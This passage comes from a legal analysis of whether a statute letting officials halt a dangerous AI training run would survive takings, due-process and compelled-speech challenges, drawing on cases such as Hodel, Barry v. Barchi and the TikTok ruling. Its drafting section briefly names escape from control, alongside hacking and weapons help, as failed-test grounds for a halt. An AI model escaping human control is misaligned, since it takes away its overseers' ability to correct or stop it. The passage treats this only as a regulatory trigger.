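The character of the action favours the government, because the order prevents a harm and officials do not use the chips themselves. The War Production Board closed gold mines in 1942, and their owners sued for compensation. They lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

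An order to hand over or delete the checkpoint would be legally riskier than a halt. In 2015 the Supreme Court required payment for raisins that growers had to set aside for the government. Officials would cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), which let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for them because they spread a disease to apple orchards. Either way, the company would normally sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and the halt would stay in force.

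### Hearings before and after the order

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing first. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and whether further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, although they expect companies to claim one based on money already spent. But on day 30 the Texas company already has a checkpoint, and it has an obvious interest in using its own chips.

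In an emergency, the government can hold the hearing after it issues the order. *Hodel*, the strip-mining case, also upheld orders that immediately stopped mining that endangered the public. The owner could ask for temporary relief and had to get an answer within five days. These orders are closely analogous to an order stopping a dangerous training run.

But the later hearing has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional, because nothing guaranteed him a quick hearing and officials could take 30 days after the hearing to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank president's request for a hearing and the decision, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

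A court would probably accept the 30 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for a hearing and a ruling. The company has a stronger argument that the process lacks independence, since no grand jury has examined the test result and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. Courts usually let the same agency investigate and decide a case, but they might be less willing to do so when judicial review comes so late.

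The company also needs to know the grounds for a halt order. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. The order should therefore identify the model, the test and the result. By contrast, a pause that Congress imposes on every developer, as the Sanders bill would, requires no individual hearing.

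### Writing a statute that survives

Congress could use the number of operations in a training run to decide which companies the law covers, and failed tests to decide when the Secretary may act. The number of operations does not depend on content, but it is not evidence that a particular run is dangerous. Failed tests are, but some of them depend on what the model says. Congress should therefore list hacking, escape from control and help with weapons as separate grounds, each sufficient alone, so that a court could uphold the law on one without ruling on the others. The Supreme Court did not decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda could justify the TikTok law, because Congress would have passed it to protect data anyway.

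Fixed expiry dates would help the government against both the takings and due process claims, since each renewal adds to the company's loss and weakens the excuse for having skipped a hearing. Written findings that compare the developer with its rivals would help against an unequal treatment claim. In a case that Mark and Scher discuss, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner but only 15 feet from her neighbours, and the Supreme Court let her sue over the difference.

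Review can be fast if Congress requires it. TikTok asked the Supreme Court to intervene on 16 December 2024, and the Court ruled 32 days later. A statute could require an independent hearing officer to answer a request for relief within five days and a judge to rule within 30.

The duty to report test results may be harder to defend than a halt to training, because it compels companies to speak. The AI company xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to LawAI, the institute behind the 2024 survey of existing authorities. An appeal is pending. Congress could reduce the risk by having developers send test results to the agency confidentially instead of publishing them.
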